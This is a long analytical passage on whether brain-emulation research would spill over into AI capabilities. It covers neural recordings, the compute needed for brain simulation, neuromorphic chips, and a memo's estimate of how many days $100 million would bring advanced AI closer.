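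In the 2025 foundation model of the mouse visual cortex, AI methods helped neuroscience rather than the reverse. Researchers recorded several mice watching natural videos and trained a network to predict how each neuron would respond. The network could then predict responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training data, such as moving dots, and it needed little extra data to adapt to a new mouse. Predicting mouse neurons doesn't make the network good at anything an AI company sells, though it could supply cleaner brain data for experiments like the one by Li and colleagues.

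### How much information do recordings contain?

The MICrONS recordings covered about 75,000 neurons at 6 to 10 images a second for about two hours. At 8 images a second, that comes to

75,000 × 8 × 7,200 ≈ 4.3 billion measurements.

Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. That is roughly 3,500 times as many items.

Recording more neurons could close this gap. A recording of a million neurons at the same speed would produce 8 million measurements a second and reach 15 trillion in about 520 hours. Schons estimates that an hour of neural recording costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. If that range held for such large recordings, the total would be between about a million dollars and several tens of millions, which a large AI company could afford.

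However, the measurements would be much less useful than the same number of text tokens. Neighbouring neurons often do similar things, the calcium signal changes little from one image to the next, and much of the variation is noise. A bigger difference is that people wrote the text to tell one another about chemistry, law and other subjects, and three weeks of recordings from a mouse watching films contain none of that information.

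Training an AI on neural recordings closely resembles distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another. Distillation works well when the teacher is better at the task than the student. The richest neural recordings currently come from animals with little to teach an AI. A mouse, for example, is a poor teacher for a modern vision system, except perhaps in coping with noise. A person would be a much better teacher, but researchers can record at most about a thousand individual human neurons at once. Brain scans cover the whole human brain, but each measurement averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds.

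Brain implants could change this if they recorded many more neurons in people. Medical demand and investment from companies such as Neuralink already support that work, so it will probably continue whether or not anyone funds emulation.

### Filling the gaps in an emulation

Emulation projects that train on recordings might create more spillover than AI companies that use the same recordings on their own. Researchers can preserve a large brain after death and map it slowly, but they can only record its activity while it is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of mammalian brains to be far more complete than recordings of them. They propose to study small animals in which researchers can both map and record the brain, learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and apply that relationship to larger brains.

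Some values would probably remain unknown. Modellers could leave these to machine learning, with a program that adjusts them until the model's activity matches the available recordings and its behaviour matches the person's. The program would minimise something like

L = L_activity + β × L_behaviour,

where β sets how much the behaviour counts.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the program has found the right values. According to Schons, a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, and the data often can't determine them all. Even a neuron with two inputs shows why. Suppose its output is

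y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and the two inputs were always equally active during the recording. Only the sum of the weights affects the fit, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 do exactly as well as 0.1 and 0.9. If the first input is later active on its own, one version responds nine times as strongly as the other. In a mouse, an experimenter could activate that input alone and settle the question. Nobody can do this for every neuron in a person.

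In 2026, the opponent of emulation research who debated Byrnes argued that filling gaps this way adds capability faster than human likeness. He reasoned that many algorithms could do a given job in the brain but a particular person's brain uses only one of them, so a search that rewards performance will usually find a different one first. Developers can also measure usefulness more easily than humanity or goodness. Even when they train a system to imitate people, as with language models, they tend to get a passable imitation long before one that works like a person inside.

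If he is right, the project would combine parts copied from a brain with parts that work but were not copied from one. The result would be more competent but less human, and the project would have shown AI companies how to do the same with any other partial emulation. It would also weaken the main safety argument for emulation.

Research on the fruit fly suggests that what a network learns depends heavily on how much the modellers fix in advance. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting circuits. They didn't know the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so they held the wiring fixed and set those properties by training the network only to detect motion. This led to something close to the fly's own solution, and the model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

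That is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, but it comes from a well-understood circuit with a single known function, and the model didn't have to learn anything after training. No one can specify the function of most of the human cortex that precisely. The objection is most convincing for plasticity, where modellers have the least data and would be most tempted to substitute a learning method from AI.

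An AI company would gain from such a hybrid, as from an enlarged mouse cortex, only if the parts copied from the brain did something its own systems could not. If those parts included a working learning rule, the company would probably want the rule and have little use for the rest of the emulation.

### A person accurate for thirty seconds

The critic imagines an emulation that behaves exactly like a particular person for thirty seconds. It reproduces the brain's fast electrical activity correctly but replaces the slower learning processes with artificial ones that do a similar job. The emulation would be capable, but it would learn from each experience slightly differently from the person, and the differences would accumulate. A day contains 2,880 periods of thirty seconds, so an error too small to notice in one of them could produce a very different mind within weeks, which would make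 the emulation hard to trust.

A more cautious project might leave out learning and copy only the brain's electrical activity. Some supporters of emulation hope this would avoid the dangerous knowledge, because nobody would have to work out how the brain learns. The critic replies that it would also lose most of the benefit, because such an emulation couldn't form lasting memories or new concepts and would stop resembling the person within minutes. He compares its usefulness to that of language models, which already exist.

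He may underrate an emulation that is restarted every thirty seconds. Language models with fixed weights can do long pieces of work by keeping notes, and the emulation might manage something similar. It would also react like a human, at least briefly, which could help someone who wanted a human judgement on a short question. But the notes would have to contain everything it had learned, and thirty seconds leaves little time to read them. AI developers would also gain little, since the emulation would lack the brain's method of learning.

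Existing recordings could help check a model that only needs to be accurate for thirty seconds, at least in the brain regions they cover. Checking whether an emulation learns as the person would requires recordings of the same neurons over weeks or months. Zanichelli and colleagues note that in every species they studied, recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan.

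## Does the engineering of brain simulations carry over to AI?

So far, engineering methods have mostly moved from AI to brain simulation. This is partly because the two kinds of network make very different demands on a computer, even though both fields run very large networks across thousands of processors.

### Counting the operations

Nobody knows how much computing power a human emulation needs, because the level of detail it must include is unknown. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues work through two narrower scenarios. In the simpler one, a neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks the total, and fires when it passes a threshold. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments, each with its own ion channels. Each synapse has a pool of resources that runs down with use and then recovers.

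The detailed scenario is the more useful one for working out the load. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and the computer updates all of them every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. One update takes about 345 operations for a neuron and 8 for a synapse:

neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

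The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, and synapses account for 98 percent of it. Each synapse takes little computation to update, but there are roughly 2,000 for every neuron.

The real requirement could be much higher. Some models divide a neuron into hundreds of compartments, and both scenarios leave out neuromodulators and non-neuronal cells.

### Why AI chips suit this work badly

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second in its matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and about 67 trillion in its ordinary units. Language models rely on the matrix units because nearly every number in one layer affects every number in the next. In a matrix of the brain's wiring, with a row and a column for every neuron, at most about one entry in 40 million would contain a connection, so a matrix unit would spend almost all its time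 multiplying by zero.

Memory is a bigger problem. A simulated synapse needs about 16 bytes to store its state, and the chip does only 8 operations each time it fetches them. An H100 can do about 20 ordinary operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it would be idle about 98 percent of the time. A language model gets many more operations from each fetch, because the chip can apply the same weight to hundreds or thousands of pieces of text before fetching the next weight.

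The following figures show how many H100s it would take to simulate a human brain in real time, considering each limit separately. They are based on each chip having 80 gigabytes of memory and reading 3 trillion bytes a second.

| Limit | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the matrix units (not usable in practice) | about 14,000 |
| Arithmetic on the ordinary units | about 210,000 |
| Storing the state of every synapse | about 34,000 |
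| Reading every synapse at every step | about 9 million |

Zanichelli and colleagues think a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when they described it, could run such a simulation. But the peak speed they give for Colossus includes its matrix units. They do warn that memory and the links between chips can make a simulation much slower than its operation count suggests.

A group led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, with 47.8 trillion synapses, a little over a quarter of the number in a human brain. According to Schons, the computer took about ten hours to simulate five minutes, because the links between the chips could not carry data fast enough.

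Faster processors won't solve this on their own. Zanichelli and colleagues report that about every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. AI companies face the same imbalance and spend heavily to reduce it, which will also help brain simulation.

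### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of the work in the calculation above is unnecessary. Neurons in the human cortex often fire only about once a second, so a computer that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second does almost all of those updates when no spike has arrived. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives.

This is possible because a synapse's behaviour between spikes is predictable. Let x be the fraction of its resources that are available, and τ the time it takes to recover. After a quiet interval Δt,

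x(t + Δt) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) × exp(−Δt / τ).

Suppose a spike reduces x to 0.5, τ is 0.8 seconds, and the next spike comes one second later. The formula gives 0.86 in one calculation, while a conventional simulation would take 10,000 small steps to reach the same value.

Handling one spike at one synapse takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, 170 trillion synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 800 times fewer than before. But the detailed neurons still need constant updates, because their voltages change continuously. They now account for about 95 percent of the arithmetic, so the total falls only about 44-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the saving as several orders of magnitude even with these neurons. On these figures, the saving for a human brain can't reach 50-fold, because the neurons alone need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Larger savings would require simpler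 neurons. The savings also shrink when many neurons fire at once, because the computer spends more time keeping track of spikes.

Event-driven simulation also avoids most memory reads, but it doesn't reduce the amount of memory needed. The computer has to keep every synapse in memory in case a spike arrives, so it would still need about 34,000 H100s.

Mixture-of-experts AI models already save work in a similar way to event-driven brain simulations. In these models, a small network sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks, so a graphics chip can skip the other sub-networks' weights in whole blocks. An event-driven simulation skips individual weights, which saves much less on a graphics chip because the chip fetches and multiplies numbers in blocks.

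### Sending spikes between processors

Brain simulators also have to divide a network among many processors. Feng's group wrote an algorithm that balanced the work and placed neurons to minimise traffic between chips. Such methods might seem useful to AI companies, which also split their models across many chips.

But processors communicate differently in brain simulation and AI training. In a brain simulation, they exchange huge numbers of tiny messages, each signaling that a neuron has fired, and a real-time simulation may have to coordinate the processors thousands of times a second. In AI training, they exchange large blocks of numbers much less often. An AI company can also redesign its model to fit its machines, while an emulation team has to keep the wiring it finds in the brain.

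AI companies are also ahead in this area. Zanichelli and colleagues note that AI engineers have spent a decade learning to train models across large clusters, while most computational neuroscientists still use one or a few graphics chips. There is no well-known case of a leading AI developer adopting a communication method from brain simulation.

### Simulators that gradient descent can train

Modellers used to set a neuron's properties by hand, changing a few values until the simulated voltage looked right. Later they used genetic algorithms, which try many sets of values, keep the best and vary them. Both approaches become slow when a model has thousands of unknown values.

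*Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that uses gradient descent, the method that trains artificial neural networks. The simulator runs a model, measures how far its activity differs from a recording, and then works backwards through every time step to calculate how much each unknown value in the model contributed to the error. A modeller who changed 100,000 unknown values one at a time would need 100,000 extra runs to find out which way to adjust each. Working backwards gives all these directions after one run, although the computer has to store or recalculate the intermediate steps. This works for detailed neuron models because their voltage rises smoothly during a spike. In simpler models, neurons fire abruptly, so researchers need other mathematical methods to get useful gradients.

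According to the abstract of *Jaxley*, the simulator can fit voltage and calcium recordings, sometimes orders of magnitude more efficiently than earlier methods. Deistler and colleagues also trained a 100,000-parameter network of realistically shaped neurons to solve a computer vision task.

The vision network shows that realistic neurons can learn a task, but it gives AI developers little reason to use them. A detailed neuron needs millions of operations for each second of simulated time, while an artificial unit needs only a multiplication and an addition per connection each time the network uses it. The network's main ingredients, gradient descent and software that calculates gradients automatically, also came from AI. In AlphaGalileo's press release, *Software optimizes simulations of the brain*, the president of the University of Tübingen calls the work a demonstration of how machine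 learning can enrich other sciences.

Any spillover from Jaxley would probably come through theory. A neuroscientist could use it to find out which features of a neuron help a network remember, and an AI developer could then copy those features without the rest of the neuron. Better simulators would also make it easier to fill gaps in an emulation by fitting it to behaviour, a step that critics of emulation consider one of the riskier ones.

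### Tests of spiking chips

Neuromorphic chips are built for networks that communicate in spikes. They keep memory close to the processors and do most of their work only when a spike arrives, so they avoid much of the data movement that slows down graphics chips. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million simulated neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, a system that Intel built from its Loihi 2 chips for Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 such systems for the neurons and more than 1,300 for the synapses.

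Some neuromorphic hardware was designed for brain simulation. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) describes how the SpiNNaker machine simulated a small piece of cortex with 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Its successor, SpiNNaker2, also has units for the arithmetic of ordinary artificial neural networks, so its designers have borrowed from AI hardware.

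*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) reports the test most relevant to AI companies, which used a language model that avoids matrix multiplication. When generating text, Loihi 2 produced three times as many tokens per second as an H100 running the same model, and used at most one-fourteenth of the energy per token. The H100 was faster at reading the prompt, because a graphics chip can process many prompt tokens at once.

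How much energy a neuromorphic chip saves over a graphics chip depends heavily on how the graphics chip is used. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) compares the neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano on removing noise from live audio, which arrives in a new piece every 8 milliseconds. Loihi 2 used 1,128 microjoules per piece. The Jetson used 36,528 when it processed the pieces one at a time, about 32 times as much. When it processed ten together, it used 3,720 per piece, about three times as much as Loihi 2, but waiting for ten pieces adds a delay that might be too long for live conversation. The Jetson also ran at higher numerical precision than Loihi 2, and a better-optimised Jetson version might have narrowed the gap further.

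Spoken-digit recognition gave a similar result. In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025), the networks were too small to use the Jetson fully when it processed one recording at a time, and much of the delay came from starting new calculations at every time step. Processing many recordings together cut the Jetson's energy per recording by up to 20 times, but each answer took longer. A data centre serving thousands of users can group inputs this way, but a hearing aid or a drone can't because it has only one stream of data.

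Loihi 2 can be slower than a graphics chip even on a task that suits it. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) tests a method in which simulated neurons compete to describe an image with as few features as possible. The graphics chip was faster by a large margin in some settings and a smaller margin in others, but Loihi 2 used far less dynamic energy, which is the energy a chip uses for the calculation itself, on top of what it uses when idle.

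Graphics chips are improving too. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) finds that Nvidia's newer B200 used less energy than the H100 in 79 to 88 percent of comparisons that held both to the same time limit. A neuromorphic chip therefore has to keep improving to preserve its lead. Loihi 2 is also harder to test independently than a graphics chip, which anyone can rent, because researchers get access to it by joining Intel's research community.

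Together, these results make a good case for using neuromorphic chips in small, low-power devices that handle one stream of data. They give much weaker support for using the chips in data centres, where companies train and run the most capable models.

### SpikingBrain

The largest recent attempt to build a language model with spikes got most of its gains from ordinary AI methods. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, trained on hundreds of graphics chips from the Chinese company MetaX. The models turn their internal signals into spikes, so many units stay silent at any moment. *SpikingBrain* reports that the models match many open transformer models after training on less than 2 percent as much data.

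The team converted existing language models and continued their training, so the new models started with most of what the old ones had learned. The 2 percent figure excludes the data used to train the original models, so it isn't evidence that spiking networks learn faster.

*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which introduces the next version, says the smaller of the first two models could begin answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner. Most of this gain probably comes from a change to attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. In standard attention, doubling a prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The smaller model uses linear attention, in which the work only doubles. AI researchers had developed linear attention years earlier, and it doesn't need spikes.

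Spikes should contribute more to the claimed energy saving of over 40-fold, but that figure is a theoretical comparison between the energy that spike-based additions should need and the energy for ordinary 16-bit multiplications. The graphics chips that trained the models were not designed to save energy when units are silent, so the saving depends on running the models on suitable hardware at scale. SpikingBrain is good evidence that developers can convert a large language model to spikes without ruining it, but it gives no sign that spikes made the model more intelligent.

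### Fixed synapses and changing synapses

Zanichelli and colleagues' two scenarios include at most the short-lived effects of recent spikes. Without long-term plasticity, the resulting emulation could not form new memories. Current tests don't require that ability. In ZAPBench, a test for models of the young zebrafish brain, a model receives ten seconds of recorded activity and must predict the next thirty.

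Adding plasticity would not be especially hard for the computer. One common model depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires a time Δt before the receiving neuron, the synapse strengthens by

Δw = A × exp(−Δt / τ),

where A sets the largest possible change and τ is a few tens of milliseconds. If the order is reversed, the synapse weakens by a similar formula. At one spike a second and about 100 operations per spike, this adds roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for a whole human brain, about a tenth of a percent of the original load. Storing the extra information might double the memory. A rule that follows the calcium in every synapse would cost more, perhaps doubling or tripling the arithmetic, but engineers could plan for that.

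Zanichelli and colleagues note that the simple timing rule fails to reproduce what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. More complicated rules do better, but nobody knows which of them real brains use, so engineers can't plan for the right one.

Errors in a learning rule also compound. Suppose a rule strengthens a synapse by one part in 100,000 too much at every spike. At one spike a second, the synapse would be about 2.4 times too strong after a day (86,400 spikes). A faster computer would not reduce this error. With fixed synapses, a small error in strength stays small, though it can still affect the network's activity.

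Simulation engineering carries less spillover when it models only fixed synapses, because engineers can work on memory, communication and speed without finding out how the brain learns. Simulating plasticity accurately requires a theory of learning. Intel's Loihi 2 chip lets programmers choose a learning rule for its synapses, but they still have to know which rule to use.

A fast simulator could also help researchers find the rule, because they could run several candidates for weeks of simulated time and discard those that failed. A funder who wants to limit spillover would therefore have reason to treat such a project as theory research, even if most of its staff are engineers.

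### Would cheaper hardware make AI more capable?

A chip that runs the same model with less energy makes the model cheaper to run, but doesn't by itself make it more capable. The saving may also be small. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, which costs about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while renting one costs around $2 an hour. Free electricity for the chip would therefore cut the bill by less than 4 percent.

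Energy use matters more when the power supply limits the size of a company's data centre, because chips that need less power let the company run more models on the same supply. Cheaper operation can also improve capability indirectly. A language model often does better on a hard problem if it can reason for longer or try several solutions. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts at each task, so a chip that generates text cheaply could also make part of training cheaper.

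Neuromorphic chips would have to work for very large models to have this effect, and they would probably still rely on other machines for training. Rager and Webster, who wrote about the safety of brain-inspired hardware, considered self-assembling networks of tiny wires, which could be cheap to make. They expected a separate digital computer to train such a network before the network ran on its own, because they knew of no training method that relied only on the network changing its own connections. If neuroscientists found a learning rule that worked well in such hardware, the devices might learn continuously at low cost, which would be a real gain in capability. Most of that gain would come from the rule, since AI companies could also try it on the chips they already have.

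Emulation funding would speed up hardware development only slightly. Intel and IBM developed their chips without a brain emulation to run on them, and AI companies can spend far more than emulation researchers on faster memory and better links. An emulation project would have to pay for the parts that AI companies don't need, such as software that keeps trillions of irregularly connected synapses in memory and delivers every spike on time.

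## How do the four components compare?

The table shows ratings for each component on the three tests for spillover. Computational theory has separate rows for learning and drives, and scanning has separate rows for the machines, the software and the finished maps. The overall ratings are judgements.

| Component | New information | Directness | Would developers have it anyway? | Spillover | Confidence |
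|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of learning | Possibly a lot, if brains learn in ways AI can't | High: a programmer can write a learning rule into existing software | Unclear: developers keep finding other methods | Highest | Moderate for the rank, low for the size |
| Theory of drives | Mostly about motives, though some drives may guide learning | Fairly high once someone can state a drive as a reward | Perhaps not: few AI researchers ask where rewards come from | Low to medium, depending on the drive | Low |
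| Scanning machines | Almost none | Very low: AI companies don't image tissue | Mostly: chip makers pay for the microscopes they need | Very low | High |
| Scanning software | Little since U-Net | High for some image tasks | Yes, and usually sooner | Low | Fairly high |
| Maps | Little from one animal, more from comparing trained and untrained ones | Low: someone must first work out what the wiring does | Partly, from smaller studies | Low for one animal, medium for comparisons | Moderate |
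| Neural recording | Some, mainly from experiments that follow learning | Low for raw data, high for a rule found in them | Partly: medicine and private companies fund similar work | Medium | Low to moderate |
| Simulation engineering | Little while synapses stay fixed | Low: brain models and AI models strain computers differently | Yes: AI companies are ahead | Low | Fairly high |

The low ratings are the least likely to be wrong. The rating for scanning machines, for example, would change only if AI companies could use equipment such as tissue slicers. Learning theory's top rank is also fairly secure, since a working account of how the cortex learns would surely be more useful to an AI developer than better software for aligning images. The size of learning theory's spillover is much less certain, and could be close to zero if AI developers already have methods that are just as good.

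The middle rows are hard to rank. Recording ranks above maps because it lets experimenters watch learning happen, but a project that mapped the brains of fifty trained mice and fifty untrained ones might reveal more than another recording of a million neurons. For these rows, a project's design probably matters more than the component it belongs to.

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, gives a reason to rate raw data below theory. He argues that researchers can't find a computational principle in neural data unless they know what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists borrowed information theory from engineering to explain how neurons encode signals, for example, and they borrowed models of memory from statistical physics. If Gershman is right, neural recordings are of little use to a developer who has no theory. But his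 argument also makes brain theory look less special, since many of its best ideas came from outside biology and AI developers can borrow from the same fields.

### An estimate in days

Funders can't tell from a ranking whether even the component with the most spillover has enough to worry about. The only published estimate of spillover in units of time is in an appendix to the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition. According to the memo, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the appendices, and the calculations are rough.

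The appendix estimates how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, which it puts at 3 percent, by the share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would buy, which it puts at 7 percent:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021.

That is 0.21 percent of a year, or about 0.8 days.

The memo's table labels this result "per year of AI timeline", which would make it 8 days if advanced AI were ten years away. That label is a mistake. Suppose advanced AI is T years away, neuroscience accounts for a share s of the progress towards it, and relevant neuroscience costs S dollars a year. Neuroscience then contributes s × T years of progress. An investment of I dollars pays for I / (S × T) of that neuroscience, so it speeds up AI by

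s × T × I / (S × T) = s × I / S.

The whole effect is 0.8 days, however far away advanced AI is, because the time until it arrives (T) cancels out. A longer wait gives neuroscience more progress to contribute to, but it also makes the $100 million a smaller share of the total. The memo's text points out this cancellation, so only the label is wrong.

The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. The memo gives $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience in one place, $1 billion to $2 billion for the relevant kinds in another, and $2 billion to $4 billion in a third. The 7 percent corresponds to about $1.4 billion. The next table shows the speed-up in days for different values of S and s.

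| Relevant neuroscience spending a year | Neuroscience's share 1% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.7 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| $1.4 billion | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| $4 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The estimated speed-ups range from about two hours to a week. They all assume that spillover rises in proportion to spending, which is reasonable when the sum is small compared with spending across the whole field. Extending the formula to the $100 billion that a human connectome might cost gives a speed-up of more than two years, but that figure is unreliable because nobody has any evidence about what spending on that scale would do.

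### Where the 3 percent comes from

The memo sorts twenty major innovations in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. Two have a strong link: the neural network itself and the convolutional network, which recognises images. Five have a weak link, including attention. The other thirteen, including backpropagation, the transformer, diffusion models and reinforcement learning from human feedback, have none.

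Based on this list, the memo puts neuroscience's share at 20 percent over the whole history and about 5 percent over the past fifteen years, but it doesn't explain how the links were weighted. Counting a weak link as half a strong one gives similar figures, 22.5 percent for the whole list and about 8 percent since 2011.

The memo's second argument is based on budgets. Spending on relevant neuroscience is roughly 2 percent of the $100 billion to $200 billion spent on AI research and development each year. If neuroscience did far more for AI than its budget suggests, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not moving tens of billions of dollars into it. The memo's average estimate is 3 percent, but its single most likely value is zero.

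Taken literally, the budget argument gives a smaller effect than the memo's headline figure of 0.8 days. If a dollar of neuroscience did as much for AI as a dollar of AI research, $100 million of neuroscience would add about six hours of AI progress, given that AI research spending is $150 billion a year. The memo's figure therefore implies that relevant neuroscience does about three times as much for AI per dollar as AI research does, which seems generous.

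Neuroscientists disagree about how much their field has contributed to AI. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador and others cite convolutional networks and reinforcement learning as key advances inspired by neuroscience. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey, goes further and credits breakthroughs in neuroscience with enabling deep learning "in large part". Gershman examined the same two advances and concluded nearly the opposite.

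Convolutional networks are based on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded neurons in the visual cortex of cats and found cells that respond to light in particular places. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima used their findings to design a layered network for recognising patterns. In his design, as in nearly every convolutional network since, all the cells in a layer are copies of one another, shifted to different positions. Hubel and Wiesel had reported that the real cells vary a lot in shape, and that the areas they respond to range from 4 to 10 degrees across.

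Using the same filter at every position was a departure from biology that turned out to be very useful. A 5 by 5 pixel filter has 25 weights and fits into 576 positions on a 28 by 28 pixel image. A network with a separate filter at each position, as in the cortex, would have to learn 14,400 weights instead of 25.

Gershman's other case is temporal difference learning, in which a program improves its forecasts of reward by comparing each forecast with the next one. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of modern reinforcement learning, wrote about animal conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same experimental data, but the algorithm appears only in the later work. Gershman reasons that if the animal data had been enough to suggest it, Sutton and Barto would probably have found it by 1981. They found it by working out what problem a learning machine has to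 solve, and then used it to explain the animal data. The well-known evidence that dopamine neurons behave similarly came later still.

Both cases show that biology wasn't enough to produce the algorithm, but it may still have made a difference. Without Hubel and Wiesel, it might have taken years longer for anyone to try layers of small local filters. Spillover depends on the length of that delay, which nobody knows. The two sides agree that exchange between the fields has become less common. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* describes the decline as large and regrettable.

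The critic of emulation research who debated Byrnes accepts that few ideas have moved from neuroscience to AI, but says this is because neuroscience hasn't got far enough to offer much. He argues that a project close to a true emulation would have a great deal to offer. This is a fair objection to applying a historical average to a project that succeeds. But $100 million is about a tenth of the expected cost of a mouse connectome, so a project with that budget would probably stop far short of the point he worries about.

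### Does private money change the estimate?

The memo's argument that AI companies would invest in neuroscience if it paid referred to the big AI companies. Some investors have since bet on neuroscience. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits more than $1 billion over ten years to brain-inspired AI. According to SiliconANGLE, the investors who valued Flourish at $2.5 billion include GV, an investment arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

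McCaleb says others have held back because commercial money has concentrated on scaling up transformers, leaving alternatives unexplored. He may be right, but his own commitment is only about $100 million a year, at most a tenth of a percent of the memo's estimate of global spending on AI research. Investors regularly put that much into long shots, so these investments are not evidence that neuroscience's true share is well above 3 percent.

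Dileep George worked at two brain-inspired companies, Numenta and Vicarious. He helped develop a theory of the cortex at Numenta and worked on vision at Vicarious, whose system learned to read the distorted text in CAPTCHAs from few examples. No leading language model uses either company's architecture.

The new money could still affect spillover in two ways. First, adding $100 million a year to the existing $1.4 billion makes any other investment a smaller share of the total, which cuts the memo's estimate by about 7 percent. Second, and more important, AI engineers could pick up discoveries faster. McCaleb complains that neuroscience and AI research have had little to do with each other, and he plans to have Doris Tsao's brain researchers work closely with George's engineers and to share the results openly. The historical record comes from a period when few teams were looking for brain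 mechanisms to use, but by 2030 several well-funded groups may be ready to try a new learning rule the week it is published.

### Applying the estimate to the components

The memo treats all emulation research alike. To compare components, one can multiply its estimate of 0.8 days of AI speedup per $100 million by each component's spillover relative to average neuroscience. Nobody has measured these multipliers, and the ones here are only illustrations. If theories of learning have five times the average spillover, spending $100 million on them would speed up AI by about 4 days. If scanning has one fifth of the average, the same sum would speed up AI by about 0.16 days, or just under four hours.

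The multipliers must average one across all relevant spending. If learning theory receives a tenth of the money, a multiplier of five means it causes half of all the spillover, and its multiplier couldn't exceed ten even if everything else contributed nothing. With the 7.3 days produced by the most alarming inputs in the table of estimates and a multiplier of ten, $100 million for learning theory would bring advanced AI about ten weeks closer.

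How a project divides its budget can matter more than the budget's size. If a project spends $90 million on scanning and $10 million on learning theory, with multipliers of one fifth and five, the scanning adds about 0.14 days and the theory about 0.4, so a tenth of the budget causes nearly three quarters of the spillover. Theory is also cheap, since a theorist needs a salary and a computer, while one advanced electron microscope can cost $10 million. A scanning project can therefore easily add a small theory group without anyone thinking of it as the risky part.

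### Do averages miss the discoveries that matter?

Progress seems to come mostly from a few large discoveries, and if so, an average is a poor guide. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify which inventions made language models more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023 (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. They also compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced.

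Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, their results imply that training became about 3,360 times as efficient. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another 3.7 came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on, and everything else they included adds up to about 2.6. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

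ln(352) / ln(3,360) = 5.86 / 8.12 ≈ 0.72.

One invention produced 72 percent of the progress. This figure is uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond that size. The experiments also leave out reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for progress to look smooth.

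The memo weights its twenty innovations equally. If they were weighted by effect instead, the transformer would dominate, and the memo finds no link between the transformer and neuroscience. Neuroscience's share of recent progress would then be even lower than 3 percent. But the memo does report a weak link between neuroscience and attention, which the transformer depends on. Crediting neuroscience with a tenth of the transformer would, on its own, put the share at 7 percent. It is hard to put much trust in an estimate that can more than double because of one judgment about a single invention.

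Two large discoveries are also too few to show where the next one will come from. Even if neuroscience were responsible for 30 percent of large discoveries, the chance that neither of two came from it would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so the record since 2012 would not be surprising.

The memo includes a separate calculation to allow for this. It assumes that current AI methods will stall, that neuroscience has a 20 percent chance per decade of supplying the missing idea, and that the idea would save five years. The expected gain is one year per decade, which raises neuroscience's share from 3 to 10 percent and the effect of $100 million from 0.8 to 2.6 days.

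The figure of 2.6 days sounds harmless, but it is an average that reflects a small chance of bringing advanced AI five years closer. Over a decade, $100 million is about 0.7 percent of relevant neuroscience spending, and 0.7 percent of a 20 percent chance is about one in 700. If all the money went to learning theory and its multiplier were ten, the chance would be one in 70. A funder who thinks five years of preparation could determine whether AI goes well might refuse that risk, and would be right to disregard the average.

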